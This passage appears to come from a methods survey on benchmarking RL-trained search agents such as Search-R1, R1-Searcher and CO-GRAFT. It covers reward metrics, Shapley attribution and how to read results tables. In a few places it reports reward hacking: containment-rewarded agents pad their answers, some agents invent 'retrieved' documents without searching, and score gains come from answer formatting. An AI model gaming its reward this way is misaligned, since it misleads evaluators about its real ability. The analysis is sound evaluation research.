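The corpus often changes along with the method. HotpotQA's questions come from an October 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Of the seven search agents that Li and colleagues list as tested on HotpotQA, two searched a 2018 copy, two a 2019 copy and three the live internet. When they gave their own 7-billion-parameter agent Google instead of the 2018 copy, its exact-match score rose by 3.9 to 6.8 points on all seven real question sets. Its average lead over the next-best agent was 3.1 points, so the choice of corpus mattered more than the choice of agent. Live search may also find web pages that contain the benchmark's questions and answers.

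Passage length has a similar effect. Three passages of 100 words give a model 300 words to read, while three whole articles may give it thousands. The longer text is more likely to contain the answer, but it also contains more irrelevant material that can lead the model to a wrong one. If two methods split documents into passages of different lengths, it is fairer to compare them at the same number of words than at the same number of passages.

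### When the metric becomes the training signal

Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries to answer a question, a program scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. This score, called the reward, is often a metric that researchers also use for testing, so the agent can learn to exploit the metric's faults.

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on questions from NQ and HotpotQA. Its reward is simply the exact match between its final answer and the gold answer:

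$$r = \text{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})$$

This formula doesn't measure searching, so an agent that remembers the answer scores as high as one that looks it up. An agent that finds the right fact but adds an extra word to its answer scores zero.

#### Exact match, containment or F1 as the reward

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model with three different rewards. The table gives the test results as exact match / containment.

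| Reward | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0 / 62.0 | 29.0 / 29.0 | 24.8 / 28.0 |
| Containment | 53.4 / 65.0 | 51.8 / 59.2 | 46.4 / 54.4 |
| Token F1 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 55.4 / 63.6 | 45.6 / 52.8 |

Song and colleagues recommend the F1 reward, which raised the average containment score to 60.6, compared with 39.7 for the exact-match reward. Almost all of that gain comes from 2Wiki and Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions. On HotpotQA, the difference is only 3.4 points.

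They suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions, but the experiment also varied the penalty for wrong answers. The exact-match and containment rewards subtracted a point for a wrong answer, while the lowest F1 reward was zero. Jin and colleagues used an exact-match reward and had no such collapse. Their best agent scored 38.2 on 2Wiki and 43.2 on Bamboogle, against 29.0 and 24.8 here. The failure may therefore be specific to this training run.

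More predictably, the agent trained with the containment reward often wrote long answers that included the right one among irrelevant material. On HotpotQA, it almost matched the F1-trained agent on containment (65.0 against 65.4) but trailed it by 4.6 points on exact match. Testing an agent with a metric other than its reward helps reveal this behaviour. Song and colleagues also had to add penalties because some agents invented "retrieved" documents without sending a query.

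The metric can change the ranking even without training. Song and colleagues report 2Wiki scores for 13 ways of using GPT-4o-mini, including IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and searching. IRCoT ranks third by containment (49.2) but last when a model judges the answers (11.4).

The question set matters for trained agents too. Song and colleagues trained an agent on HotpotQA and 2Wiki. It led the best GPT-4o-mini method by 18.6 points on containment on HotpotQA, but trailed the same method by 1.4 points on MuSiQue, which wasn't in its training data.

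#### Which part of the agent improves?

An agent can score higher after training without having become better at searching. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) divided a search agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. They then had the trained agent and its untrained starting model answer questions together, with one or the other writing the text for each role, and tested all 16 ways of dividing the roles.

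Let N be the set of four roles, and v(S) the exact-match score when the trained agent handles the roles in S and the untrained model handles the rest. The credit for role i is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(3-|S|)!}{4!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the rise in the score when the trained agent takes over role i, averaged over every order in which it could take over the four roles. The four values add up to the total gain, and the table shows each as a percentage of that gain.

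| Starting model and questions | EM before and after | Reasoning | Decision | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ | 15.8 → 45.2 | 70 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | 25.5 → 48.2 | 40 | 9 | 13 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 18.3 → 44.1 | 45 | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NQ | 2.1 → 17.2 | 27 | 26 | 0 | 47 |

Better search queries accounted for at most 16% of the gain in the main experiments. In a separate test, Chandradevan and colleagues gave the untrained model the passages the trained agent found, and its score rose by at most 3 points. Letting the trained agent do the reasoning added 11 to 22 points. The reasoning role includes planning, reading the passages and some formatting, so its large share may partly reflect better use of documents.

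Some of the gain came only from the format of the answer. During training, the share of NQ questions that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered in the required format rose from 79% to 100%. Under more lenient scoring, the answer role's share of the gain fell from 38% to −5%. The small Llama model stopped searching altogether during training, yet its score rose by 15 points as its share of properly formatted answers went from 40% to 100%.

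The agents also don't seem to have learned when to stop searching. For one Qwen agent, always searching once on NQ and twice on HotpotQA scored within a point of letting the agent decide. Chandradevan and colleagues chose the best fixed number of searches using the same questions they tested on, which slightly favours the fixed rule. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, so results may differ for larger agents.

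### Reading one results table

Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 improves on retrieval-augmented generation by 41%. Their exact-match results for Qwen2.5-7B show where that figure comes from. The Search-R1 version in these results was trained from the base model and scores slightly higher on TriviaQA than the version used in the comparison with FictionalHot.

| Method | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Mean |
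|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| RAG, one search | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| R1, trained without search | 29.7 | 53.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

The 41% gain compares Search-R1's mean score of 43.1 with RAG's 30.4, but Search-R1 had extra training and the RAG model did not. R1 had the same training without search, so it is the better control for answering without documents. On TriviaQA, Search-R1 scores 23.0 points above the direct answer but only 9.9 above R1, so much of the 23.0-point gap comes from training, which also taught the model to answer in the expected form.

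The measured benefit of search depends heavily on the question set. Search-R1 beats R1 by 25.5 points on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, but by only about 10 on TriviaQA. A paper that reported only TriviaQA would make search look much less useful than one that reported only PopQA.

The order of the two middle rows, RAG and R1, depends on the question set. RAG beats R1 on NQ, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, but loses on 2Wiki, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. RAG averages 44.2 to R1's 34.6 on the first three sets, whose questions mostly need one fact, while R1 averages 22.4 to RAG's 20.0 on the four multi-hop sets. On 2Wiki, RAG scores lower than answering directly, so the passages from a single search may have hurt accuracy more than they helped.

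The table also suggests that searching in several steps helps mainly on questions that require it. If the separate gains from training and a single search added up, Search-R1 would score 51.2 on NQ, 71.6 on TriviaQA and 45.4 on PopQA. Its actual scores are about the same or lower. On the four multi-hop sets, it beats the corresponding sums by 5 to 12 points. The sums are rough, because training and search can correct answers to the same questions.

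Fine-tuning on example answers can raise a model's score even when it doesn't search. The original table also includes a model that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on example answers from NQ and HotpotQA. Without documents, fine-tuning raised its NQ score from 13.4 to 31.8 but lowered its TriviaQA score from 40.8 to 35.4. Search-R1 was trained on the same two sets, so its results on the other five are better evidence of how it would handle new questions.

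The size of the lead also depends on which version of Search-R1 is compared. Jin and colleagues trained four versions at this model size, using two starting models and two training algorithms. The four mean scores range from 35.0 to 43.1, and the lowest is less than 5 points above RAG's.

The table has no row for gold documents. Search-R1 is marked wrong on four out of five MuSiQue questions, and the table doesn't show whether it failed to find the evidence, misread it, or gave a correct answer that exact match rejected. Running the same agent with the gold paragraphs and checking by hand a sample of the answers marked wrong would separate these causes.
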